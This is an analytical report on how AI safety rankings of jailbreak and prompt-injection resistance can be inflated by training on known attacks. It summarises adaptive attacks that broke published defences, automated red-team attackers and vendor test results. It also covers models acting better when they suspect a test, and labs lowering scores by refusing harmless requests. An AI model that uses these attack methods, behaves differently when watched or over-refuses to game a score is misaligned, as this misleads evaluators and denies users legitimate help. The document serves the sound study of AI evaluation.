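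*Adversarial* failure involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people relying on the measure. In a standard story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. If a high rank wins customers, a lab has a reason to lower its ASR as cheaply as it can. Buying an attack collection and training on it may cost much less than making a model robust.

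These failures differ in how much damage they do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, the damage is slight. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers. By analogy, a ranking may keep much of its value if every lab gains a point or two from known attacks, but if a few labs gain 15 points, they may fill the top places whether or not their models are the safest.

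### The argument, premise by premise

The case against trusting such a ranking has four premises:

1. Labs can obtain the ranking's attacks or close relatives of them.
2. Training on those attacks lowers a model's ASR on them.
3. The gain carries over only partly to other attacks.
4. The ranking counts the whole gain as safety.

If all four are true, a lab can improve its model's score by more than it improves the model's safety.

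#### Can labs obtain the attacks?

Labs can train on the attacks in a public test. For Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, labs can get attacks closely related to those in the test from Gray Swan, but there is no sign that they can get the private items. Access doesn't prove that a lab trained on what it received. If a ranking's attacks came from people who supplied nothing to any lab, labs could not buy those attacks and train on them.

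#### Does training lower ASR on those attacks?

This is the most likely of the four premises to hold, because a competent lab can nearly always train a model or a filter to stop particular texts. It is less likely to hold when attackers can try many times, because training may improve a model's single-attempt score much more than its score after many attempts.

#### Does the gain carry over only partly?

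Most of the disagreement is about this premise. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the best defence cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on strategies it had seen and more than 15-fold on unseen variants of them. The protection carried over only partly to the variants, but a 15-fold cut is still very large. The experiment didn't test strategies the defence had seen no examples of.

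Other results suggest that training can carry over even between classes of attack. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence against attacks that add an optimised string of text to a request. The defence also reduced the success rate of three other classes of attack, in one case from 38% to 4%. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence trained on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, almost the same as when it was trained on three families of attack. Both versions also wrongly refused about 10% of requests in a test of over-caution.

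So narrow training data does not always produce narrow resistance, and Lab A's one-point gain on new classes is only one possible outcome. If the gain on the collection carried over fully to new classes, training on the collection would not harm the ranking. How much carries over depends on the training method, and a ranking company cannot work it out from its own test scores.

#### Does the ranking count the whole gain as safety?

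Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between describing a result, drawing a wider inference from it and making a value judgement. "Lab A's model failed on 2% of these attacks" is a description, and it stays true however the lab trained the model. "Lab A's model fails on 2% of attacks like these" is an inference, and training on the test's own texts undermines it. "Lab A's model is safer than Lab B's" is a judgement that also depends on which attacks matter most. A careful company may publish only descriptions, but people use safety rankings to find out which model is safer, and sorting a table by ASR encourages them to make that judgement.

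A company can weaken this premise by reporting results on new classes of attack separately. Each lab's access to the collection also matters. If every lab trains on the same collection and gains about equally, all the scores overstate safety, but the ranking may still be right. If one lab has more of the collection than the others, or trains on it more heavily, the ranking is also in doubt.

### The case for training on known attacks

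The strongest reply to this argument is that red teaming is supposed to lead to better scores, because testers look for attacks so that developers can stop them. A lab that left a known jailbreak working to keep a ranking meaningful would be putting its users at risk. And if the attack success rate on known attacks falls from 20% to 2%, people who try those attacks will succeed a tenth as often, as the score shows.

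Labs have no perfect alternative either. Peng and colleagues point out that no defence had resisted every attack, and that people had publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of their release. They propose that labs watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples of one, quickly block the whole class. A lab that follows this plan defends its model by continually training on known attacks.

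Real attackers also reuse attacks. In January 2025, Google published research on how hackers and propagandists had used its Gemini model. TechTarget reports that they tried basic, publicly available jailbreaks, which failed. Fortune (2025) reports that one group tried several published prompts to get the model to write attack code. Google also describes attackers using the old technique of posing as students or researchers. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) assumes reuse in its simulation, where novices choose well-known jailbreaks and experienced users choose whichever ones are attracting attention. The paper doesn't measure this behavior, but the assumption is plausible because copying a prompt takes far less skill than inventing one.

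The two-lab example supports much of this reply. If new classes make up less than 36% of real attacks, attacks succeed less often against Lab A's model than against Lab B's, whatever the mix of the remaining attacks. If they make up more than 59%, Lab B's model always does better. Between those figures, which model does better depends on how many of the other attacks are exact copies. For a business worried about bored customers pasting in jailbreaks from the internet, Lab A's model may well be the better choice.

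But attackers can respond. They reuse known attacks because some of them work, so once a lab has fixed those, determined attackers have a reason to try others. An attacker who can choose the kind of attack will use a new class against Lab A and succeed 19% of the time, compared with 12% against Lab B. Google's evidence is also incomplete, because its researchers can only report attempts they notice, and they are more likely to recognise a famous jailbreak that fails than an unfamiliar one that works.

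The severity of the harm also matters. Blocking a jailbreak after its first few successes works well against spam, where each success does little damage, but it is a poor defense against requests for help making a biological weapon, where one success could be enough. For harms that severe, resistance to new classes of attack deserves much more weight than their share of everyday attacks would suggest.

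### Training on paraphrases

A lab might have a language model rewrite each attack in the collection hundreds of times and train on the results. Peng and colleagues did something similar, using a language model to imitate the few attacks their defences had seen. It wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, covering a range of harmful requests. Generating more imitations per example made their best defence much stronger.

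Training on paraphrases of known attacks is better than memorizing their exact wording, because it can teach a model or filter to resist that class of attack. But it also makes hidden tests of the same classes less informative, because some paraphrases may closely resemble the hidden attacks, even if the lab has never seen those attacks and has broken no rule.

It also matters which part of an attack the lab rewrites. An attack has a goal, such as obtaining a phishing email, and a technique for getting the model to cooperate. Testing new goals with the same technique shows whether a defence has merely memorised requests. *Snare* passed a test like this, in which the researchers reworded the harmful requests. Such a test cannot show whether the defence would hold against a new technique, so success on paraphrases is evidence only about unseen attacks of the same classes.

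### Training only on attacks against one's own model

A lab that receives only the attacks that broke its own model has the strongest claim to be doing ordinary repair, because it has learned of specific faults in its product and fixed them. Its customers benefit, and other people may too if it publishes the method.

The ranking is harder to defend if the company tests models with the same attacks it sells to labs for training, because each lab has then seen the attacks most likely to succeed against its model. The developer of a weak model also receives more attacks to train on than the developer of a strong one, so the weak model can appear to catch up faster than it really does.

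Withholding the attacks on rivals' models from a lab does not fully separate its training data from the test. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes that attacks transfer between models, even from open ones to closed ones, so a lab's own share of a collection may prepare its model for much of the rest. A fairer test of the repair would use fresh attacks that testers developed on models outside the ranking.

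### Filtering the test's phrasing

A lab can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks phrases common in the test. This is the clearest case of a better score without a safer model. An attacker who words the attack differently gets past the filter, which also blocks people who use the same phrases innocently.

A lab can unintentionally improve a score without making its model safer. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that filters for prompt injection had learned to treat words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack, so they flagged harmless sentences that contained them. Some newer filters still have this weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing one, two or three of these trigger words. One filter, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard, the filter that the paper introduces,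 flagged none.

Filters can do more than match phrases. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, rules that matched text patterns worked well on the attack strategies used to create them, but lost much more of their effect on new variants than a retrained classifier did. A tester can check whether a filter relies on phrasing by rewording the attacks and adding harmless texts that contain the suspicious phrases. A filter that does will miss many of the reworded attacks and block many of the harmless texts.

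This shortcut raises scores more when a test is repetitive, as with the contest attacks that shared one template. Golchin and Wetter found that, at a strict similarity threshold, more than 45% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular public test set, were near-copies of others.

### Refusing harmless requests

On a ranking that counts only successful attacks, a model that refused everything would come first, and so would an agent that abandoned its task whenever it found an instruction in an email.

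A lab can also lower its ASR by refusing only some requests. Suppose a third invented lab has a model that starts at 20% like the others. If the lab made its model refuse four requests in ten at random, its ASR would fall to 12% on known texts, unseen attacks and new classes. It would match Lab B on every test without being any better at recognising attacks. A real lab would target its refusals better, for instance by declining most questions about chemistry or computer security. That would lower its ASR with fewer refusals overall, but most of the people refused legitimate help would be students, nurses and security staff.

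To catch this, testers need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test that pairs prompts that only sound dangerous with prompts that are dangerous. The lab lists it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a test with two sets of prompts, in which a model should answer everything in the harmless set and refuse everything in the toxic one. Artificial Analysis includes a version of OR-Bench in its Safety Index.

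Combining results on harmful and harmless requests in one score reduces the benefit of refusing more often, but may not eliminate it. The index's score favours refusals, and in any simple weighted average that does so, a model's score rises if it refuses one more harmful request in a hundred and one more harmless request in a hundred. That may be a sensible trade-off for the severe harms the index covers, but separate scores would let readers decide for themselves.

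Labs can also train on tests of harmless requests when the prompts are public. A lab could teach its model to answer the harmless questions on the list but leave it just as likely to refuse similar questions from users.

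## What happens to scores once the attacks are known

Labs train their models against known attacks, and several say so. It is harder to show that a lab has trained on the exact items behind a safety ranking. Direct evidence would be a match between the test items and the training data, or a statement from the developer that it trained on them. A test that every new model passes is weaker evidence, because models that had really become safer would pass it too.

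### A training set that became a test

Around the end of 2023, Anthropic said it had made costly red-teaming data freely available. It said other developers trying to make their models safer had downloaded one dataset, which it did not name, hundreds of thousands of times.

In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University used Anthropic's released attacks in *HELM Safety*. They wanted a standard set of safety tests because each developer was reporting results on its own narrow selection. They ran 24 models through five tests, one of which consisted of 38,961 of Anthropic's attacks, and a language model judged how harmful each reply was. Only three of the models they looked at already had full published results on the Anthropic attacks, and all three were made by Anthropic.

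The Stanford AIMS Lab, which catalogues AI tests, now lists *Anthropic Red Team* as saturated. Its entry covers 995 items and 81 models. The lab also notes that the data now measures something different, because the original transcripts record people attacking 12 configurations of Anthropic's own models, while HELM Safety uses the same texts as a static test.

Anthropic gave these attacks away to help developers improve their models. The attacks then became part of a ranking of those models, and later stopped separating the best ones. Any lab could have had the attacks before its models were tested, but the record does not show that any of the 81 models trained on them. Scores could also have saturated for other reasons. Models may have become better at refusing harmful requests of every kind. The attacks are also old enough that people wrote them to break early Anthropic models, and a much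 stronger model might resist them without having seen one. To separate these causes, someone would need to test the same models on a second set of attacks, gathered in the same way but never released.

### Test prompts in safety-training data

Some public attack prompts also appear in public safety training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, planned to train small models on safety data from Tülu 3, a public collection of training data, and then attack them with prompts from seven public sources. Tülu 3's safety data includes jailbreaks that people had used on real systems, and it also contained some of the test prompts. Chang and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts before running the experiment.

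Anyone who trains a model on Tülu 3 and scores it on those tests without the same check will be testing it partly on prompts it was trained on, even if they don't intend to cheat. The effect on the score is unknown, because Chang and colleagues removed those prompts instead of measuring it.

They also repeated part of their experiment with other public safety data. Some of it came from a different part of the Anthropic repository that HELM Safety lists as the source of its red-team attacks. Researchers evidently train models on Anthropic's released safety data.

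Developers of closed models publish much less about their training data, but they do report patching. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) says that outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks and that the company patched most of them in its Meta AI product before launch. This is direct evidence of training or filtering against known attacks, but not of any effect on rankings, because the jailbreaks came from private testing that Meta arranged for its own model.

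### How little a good score on fixed attacks can mean

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether defences that stop nearly all the attacks on a fixed list also stop a good share of new ones. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero when first published.

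The team attacked each defence adaptively. In every round, the attacker proposed candidate attacks, scored them, kept the promising ones and used them to produce the next batch. Some methods used a language model to propose candidates and updated its parameters based on what worked. Others repeatedly altered the best attacks so far, or used calculations on the target model's internals. For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to succeed.

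| Type of defence | Number tested | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that remind the model of its task or rules | 3 | above 95% |
| Training the model on attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | 4 | above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

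The defences in the second row are the closest match to a lab that trains on an attack collection. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had an ASR of 2% on the fixed attacks in a public test for AI agents and 96% under the adaptive search in the same setting. Many of the attacks that beat these defences imitated instructions from the system's operator, a simple idea that their training did not cover.

These percentages don't predict how often a real attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. They also let the attackers see the filters' confidence scores, which a criminal could rarely do. They warn against comparing the defences, because they tested them under different conditions, and they accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated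 attacks.

Even so, the gap between 2% and 96% is hard to explain away. The lower figure was measured correctly, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues go further and say that defences with near-zero rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks, though this is their impression from experience and they did not measure a correlation.

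People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 participants joined an online contest to attack some of the defences. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them and the fixed attacks in none.

Nasr and colleagues think training against attacks can work if it keeps generating new ones, each aimed at the current version of the model. They take the idea from research on image recognition, where this method helped but training on a fixed set of altered images gave protection that soon failed. A model that faces the same thousand attacks can learn to spot whatever those attacks have in common. If the attacker keeps adjusting, each shortcut stops working soon after the model learns it. In the image research, even this method protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

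### GPT-Red

OpenAI has built a training method on this principle. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company used automated red teaming to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent before attackers could use them. OpenAI followed in July 2026 with its strongest automated attacker, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026).

GPT-Red is a language model that learned to attack other models by playing against them. Each scenario sets out what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or the output of a software tool, and what would count as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, sees how the defending model responds and tries again. It earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. As the defenders learn, GPT-Red's old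 attacks stop earning rewards, so it has to find stronger and more varied ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs.

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker versions for each production model since GPT-5.3.

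#### What the models gained

The most capable GPT-5.6 model, Sol, failed a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection as the company's best model from four months earlier. In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time. OpenAI reports that Sol's general abilities did not suffer and that it did not refuse more legitimate requests, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

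OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) continues the series. The table shows how often attacks got past the two models in OpenAI's own tests.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | 41% | 8.5% |

The first two rows come from tests built on GPT-Red. For the third, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol 59%. Sol resisted almost all attacks of one kind but still failed against another kind about four times in ten, so a reader who saw only the first row would have greatly overestimated how hard the model was to misuse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that the injection figures count attempts in OpenAI's test environments and do not measure the chance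 of a breach in real use.

OpenAI measured GPT-Red's success in environments it had kept out of training, so the models had not simply memorised the test. But GPT-Red was also the attacker during training, so a score of 0.05% is strong evidence about new attacks of the kinds it tends to write and weaker evidence about attacks it would never produce.

Even a known class of attacks can be hard to eliminate. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says the rate for Sol is below 10%, a large improvement but still far from 0.05%.

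Outside tests also report higher attack success rates than labs' own tests. Astra's rate is 7.6% in PromptArmor's ranking, while OpenAI reports 0.21% for indirect injection. The two figures may measure different things, and one test may use harder attacks. But we would also expect a gap like this if training against one attacker only partly protects a model against others.

#### Saturated tests

When OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, it said its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. It has since dropped two older prompt-injection tests from its system cards for the same reason. OpenAI does not say that it trained on any of these tests, and it did not need to, because a lab that can generate millions of attacks will probably produce many that resemble those in a public test. Its models will then do well on that test even if no one at the lab has looked at it.

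That makes it less important who has bought which collection. OpenAI built an internal copy of the environments from the indirect injection contest that Gray Swan hosted, and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 there. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-Red handled unfamiliar scenarios, and says these differed from the ones it had trained on. But a lab with a copy of a ranking's environments and a strong automated attacker can make its own close variants of the ranking's attacks, and can keep making them after the ranking company stops selling any.

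The 84% also matters because GPT-5.1 had looked fairly safe in much the same scenarios when the attackers were people with a few weeks and a prize to win, but looked very unsafe once the attacker improved.

### What labs report about vendors' tests

System cards sometimes include scores from the companies that sell attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports two tests by Gray Swan that rank Anthropic's models in different orders.

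The first test replays a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, chosen because they worked on several models. The second test uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained Shade on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones.

| Model | Fixed attacks, one try | Fixed attacks, 15 tries | Shade, all attempts | Scenarios Shade broke at least once |
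|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is the safest of the three on the fixed attacks, but Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, did better against Shade than all three, with Shade succeeding in 0.3% of attempts and in seven scenarios. With Anthropic's extra protections against prompt injection switched on, Shade's success rate fell to 2.05% against Fable 5.1 and 0.39% against Opus 5, and the order stayed the same.

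The reversal probably occurred because Shade had practised on the test scenarios and could make many more attempts. Fable 5.1 may also share more weaknesses with the earlier Claude models that Shade learned on. The fixed attacks also include agents that use other tools or operate a screen, but this difference is unlikely to explain the reversal, because Fable 5.1's rate on the fixed attacks was only 0.3% after 15 tries on the coding scenarios alone.

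Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", citing Nasr and colleagues. But the same document's opening summary describes the model as Anthropic's most robust to date on the fixed test and leaves out the Shade result.

The scores for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, because a safety filter can send that model risky requests about computer security or biology. This happened in 23% of the runs on the fixed attacks and about half of the coding runs. It seems to have made little difference to the result, since attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

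#### Did the vendor's attacks go into training?

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their training data too generally to show whether it includes attacks from Gray Swan, which gives its partner labs the contest data on their own models. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, "public and private datasets" and synthetic data, and the private datasets may or may not include those attacks. OpenAI refers only to diverse datasets.

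OpenAI is more specific about its own attackers. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, it had one attacker write half the prompts and kept that attacker out of the training data. A second test used attackers that adjust over a long conversation. OpenAI held these out too and describes them as quite different from the ones in training. Astra improved on earlier models in this second test too, which is better evidence of general robustness than its near-perfect scores against GPT-Red. If labs gave the same kind of information about each vendor's attacks, readers could tell how far to trust that vendor's score.

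The evidence that labs have trained on the private items behind a vendor's ranking is at best indirect. Labs receive similar attacks, they train on attacks in general, and scores improve faster on fixed tests than on some others. All of this would be true even if no lab had seen a private item.

### When one model supplies the attacks

OpenAI points out that its earlier models were bound to do badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks, because its attackers wrote the prompts specifically to break those models. A newer model can look better on such a set just because the prompts weren't written to break it.

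Anthropic describes the same problem in Gray Swan's test. Models that people attacked in the contests usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than other models, because the attackers tailored many of their attacks to specific models. Anthropic therefore no longer reports scores for models that were used in the recent contests.

The experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how specific to one model a weakness can be. For each of 25 mixtures of training data, they took three small models whose initial training (pretraining) differed only in its random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 replies to each prompt, and checked whether the same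 prompts broke the same models.

| What differed between two models | Correlation between the prompts that broke them |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the safety training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| The pretraining seed and the training data | 0.779 |

Two models that shared their pretraining had almost the same pattern of weaknesses. Changing the seed lowered the correlation between the models' patterns a good deal, even though the developer's choices were all the same, and changing the data as well lowered it only slightly more. A model's pattern on 50 random prompts was enough to identify its pretraining run from among 75 with 98% accuracy.

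The practical effect was largest for individual attack templates. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 of them on each model. The best template for one model was also the best for a model with a different pretraining seed in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when the models differed only in the order of their safety training.

This result is easy to overstate. A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and most prompts that worked well on one model worked on the others. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model worked only about 7% less often on a model with a different seed. How often a model broke depended more on its training data than on its seed. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the study counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal as a break, even if the content was harmless.

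#### How a collection can favour a model

Suppose models X and Y are each vulnerable to 1,000 of 100,000 possible attacks, and 600 of those attacks work on both. The models are equally safe. If testers build a collection by attacking X until 100 attacks succeed, about 60 of those will also work on Y. A ranking based on this collection would make Y look much safer, because the attack success rate would be 100% for X and about 60% for Y.

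Then X's developer receives the 100 attacks and trains X to resist 90 of them, which doesn't change how X responds to any other attack. Of the 100,000 possible attacks, 910 still work on X and 1,000 work on Y. But X now scores 10% on the collection while Y still scores 60%, so X appears to be six times as safe as Y.

The collection first made the model whose failures supplied it look much less safe than it was, and then much safer. Anthropic leaves out models that people attacked in a contest, which removes the first distortion but not the second. If a developer received the attacks, its next model's score is still inflated, and that model stays in the table because it was never in the contest.

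Real collections are less lopsided, because they combine attacks on many models. But the attacks that distinguish between the leading models still tend to be ones developed against those models, as in Gray Swan's contest. The findings of Chang and colleagues also suggest that a lab's data on its own model would be most useful for a successor built on the same pretraining run, since the two would probably share most of their weaknesses. A developer that starts a new pretraining run might find that its old attack data covers fewer of the new model's weaknesses.

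### Models that suspect a test

A model could also do well on a public test because it recognises that someone is testing it. The most frequently cited evidence for this comes from Meta's Muse Spark.

Meta used a classifier to measure how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it suspected it was being tested. The summary of Meta's report gives rates of 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones, but the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The results for the individual tests average about 17.6% and 0.9%, so the lower pair seems to be correct for the published data. Two versions of a single deception test, at about 36% each, raise the public average considerably. The other four public tests average 8.6%, which is still well above the internal tests.

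These tests measured things like whether the model lies, cheats on impossible tasks or invents details of a missing image, and none of them used an attack collection. Meta says the gap may exist because the model picked up public discussion of the benchmarks during training, or because the internal scenarios seemed more realistic. Only the first explanation involves the training data, and it would mean the model trained on discussion of the tests, not on the test items.

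On three of the tests, all of them public, Muse Spark behaved better when it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. For example, it correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions 82% of the time when it voiced a suspicion, compared with 57% when it didn't. Meta found no clear difference on the other tests, and it calls this analysis preliminary. The suspicion may not have caused the improvement, because a question that is obviously a trick may be easier both to recognise as a test and to get right.

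The Muse Spark figures show only what might be true of attack rankings, and confirming it would require tests with actual attacks. Kili Technology treats the figures as proof. It describes the gap as a signal leak that "breaks the assumption underneath every public adversarial leaderboard". It recommends private attack data written by experts, and sells a platform for producing such data.

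## Conflicts of interest in commercial safety rankings

Kili Technology may be right that developers need private attack data, but it sells such data, so readers should look for support from a source that doesn't. They should be just as cautious about a ranking company that does business with the labs it ranks.

A ranking company has a conflict of interest when its income, its owners' wealth or its staff's careers depend partly on which results it publishes. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the money and staff that connect AI companies, charities and evaluators, and argues that this structure is the problem, whatever the people in it intend. He borrows a test from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models: would a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a possible conflict?

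A safety ranking can be biased even when every figure in it is correct. A tester has to choose a denominator, a number of tries, a judge and the models' settings. Five such choices with two defensible options each give 32 possible tables, and a lab may do well in some and badly in others. If an analyst double-checks the method whenever a big customer scores badly, but not when it scores well, the published tables will come to favour big customers.

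### Payment from the labs

Labs pay Gray Swan for private red teaming, and four developers paid for the prizes in its October contest. The prize money goes to participants, but Gray Swan earns revenue from private testing, and a lab that disliked its public score could take that work to a competitor. Ratings firms in other fields treat this as a routine risk. Clarity AI's *Conflict of Interest Management* lists, among the firm's own conflicts, fees that could appear to give the firm a reason "to alter rating outcomes to retain clients".

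A company that ranks labs has less incentive to favour one over another when both are customers. Gray Swan works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so favouring one would disadvantage the others. This does not protect developers that buy nothing. The paying labs might also all welcome a test that made the leading models look safe. Possible signs of bias are therefore customers scoring better than non-customers and tests that are easy for the strongest models to pass.

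Gray Swan has published unflattering results about a sponsor. It reports on its tracker that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs on the reward-hacking benchmark, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind had helped to pay for the October contest a few weeks earlier. This is evidence against crude favouritism, although it does not rule out a subtler bias.

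Labs can also reward an evaluator with access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that an evaluator who hopes to be invited to the next assessment has a reason to be lenient in the current one. This matters less for a public ranking, because a company can test released models without an invitation, but Gray Swan's private tests before release do depend on one.

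### Selling data that can improve a rank

Gray Swan can sell its attacks more easily if labs that buy them then rise on the Frontier Hazard Tracker than if their scores stay the same. It therefore has a commercial reason to prefer tests on which training with Arena attacks raises scores, and less reason to add new classes of attack, on which the same training might have almost no effect. This incentive would exist even if no test item ever leaked.

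But Gray Swan also has a financial reason to keep looking for new weaknesses, as the public wants, because a lab whose models resisted every attack would stop buying them. It doesn't have to include those weaknesses in the public ranking, though, and can sell them privately first.

Scale AI similarly sells training data and red teaming to AI developers while publishing the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models partly on private tests. Keeping the questions private does not remove Scale's interest in showing that its data works.

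### Selling defences

A company that sells defences benefits when its test results alarm people. Gray Swan sells runtime security to businesses, and a high attack success rate (ASR) gives them a good reason to buy it. PromptArmor, another security company, has a similar incentive.

Evaluators outside the ranking business can have this conflict too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) argues that public outside assessments of how labs develop AI are urgently needed. Apollo is one of OpenAI's outside assessors and promotes its own monitoring product, Watcher. If Apollo found in an assessment that labs monitor their AI agents poorly, the finding would also help it sell Watcher.

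This conflict tends to inflate attack success rates more than it changes the models' ranking. If a tester doubled every model's rate by using more persistent attackers, the ranking might stay the same. The conflict therefore matters less to readers who only want to know which model is safer than to those who need to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

### Ranking one's own products and partners

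The tracker includes a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name Gray Swan has used for models it has hardened against attack. The unmodified Nemotron did so badly in the November contest that it is a good model for showcasing a product that makes models safer.

In this case Gray Swan writes the test, keeps the items private, improves the model and publishes the score. Even if the Cygnet team never saw a test item, it could know which kinds of attack its colleagues consider important. Readers can at least see from the label whose product it is. The result would be more convincing if an outside team ran both versions of Nemotron on attacks Gray Swan had never seen.

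NVIDIA is also Gray Swan's partner on 12 of the benchmarks. Its help may have made them more useful to businesses, but a developer that helps decide what a test measures can steer it towards problems its own models already handle well, and also learns early what the test will cover. Prompt injection is not one of the 12 in the launch announcement, so NVIDIA didn't help write the test behind the Cygnet result.

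Credits to partners, such as Meta's on the reward-hacking benchmark, would be more useful if they included the partner's role, because paying for computing time is very different from choosing the scenarios.

### Owners, boards and job offers

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and co-founder of Gray Swan, leads the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, as Ammon News reported in *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). The committee has the final say on releasing new OpenAI models, including Astra, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer, and a good rank for an OpenAI model reflects well on a release that Kolter's committee approved.

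There is no sign that Kolter influences the tracker's scores, and OpenAI's models also do well in PromptArmor's ranking. But if he still has a financial interest in Gray Swan, he should stay out of its decisions about how to test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's committee should know of that interest when it considers evidence from Gray Swan.

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on superintelligence. The stake carries no voting rights, which limits Meta's formal control over Scale's leaderboards. But Meta now owns nearly half of a company that ranks its rivals' models. Scale's data business also gains if those rankings make Scale look good.

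A competitor of the lab being assessed can also own a stake in the evaluator. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and became an outside assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. He notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such a tie might make an assessor harsher, and a rule that covered only payments from OpenAI would not address it.

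Jobs can also create conflicts of interest. Evaluators who follow AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluation from a group of research organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, state whether any of their staff also work for the lab or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still, accurately, "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

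### What Gray Swan's safeguards would catch

Gray Swan's stated safeguards for the tracker are its own funding, editorial control and a conflict policy.

The company pays for its public evaluations itself, which prevents the most obvious problem, a lab buying a particular score. But the company is still not financially independent of labs, because it funds the public tests from the same business that sells private ones. A lab could punish a bad score by canceling a private contract.

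Editorial control should stop a sponsor or partner from blocking or rewriting a result. It offers less protection against choices Gray Swan makes to suit a customer without being asked. It also cannot undo a partner's earlier influence on what a benchmark measures.

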